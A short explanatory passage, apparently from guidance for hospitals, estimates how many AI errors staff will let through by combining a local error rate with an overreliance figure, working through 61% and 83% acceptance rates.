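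To estimate how many errors its staff will let through, a hospital needs its AI's local error rate as well as an overreliance figure. If the AI gives 10,000 answers a year and 2% are wrong, staff who accept 61% of the wrong answers will let through 122 errors. If they accept 83%, as in the example of rare errors, they will let through 166. Until the hospital has measured its own staff, it should plan for a range like this.
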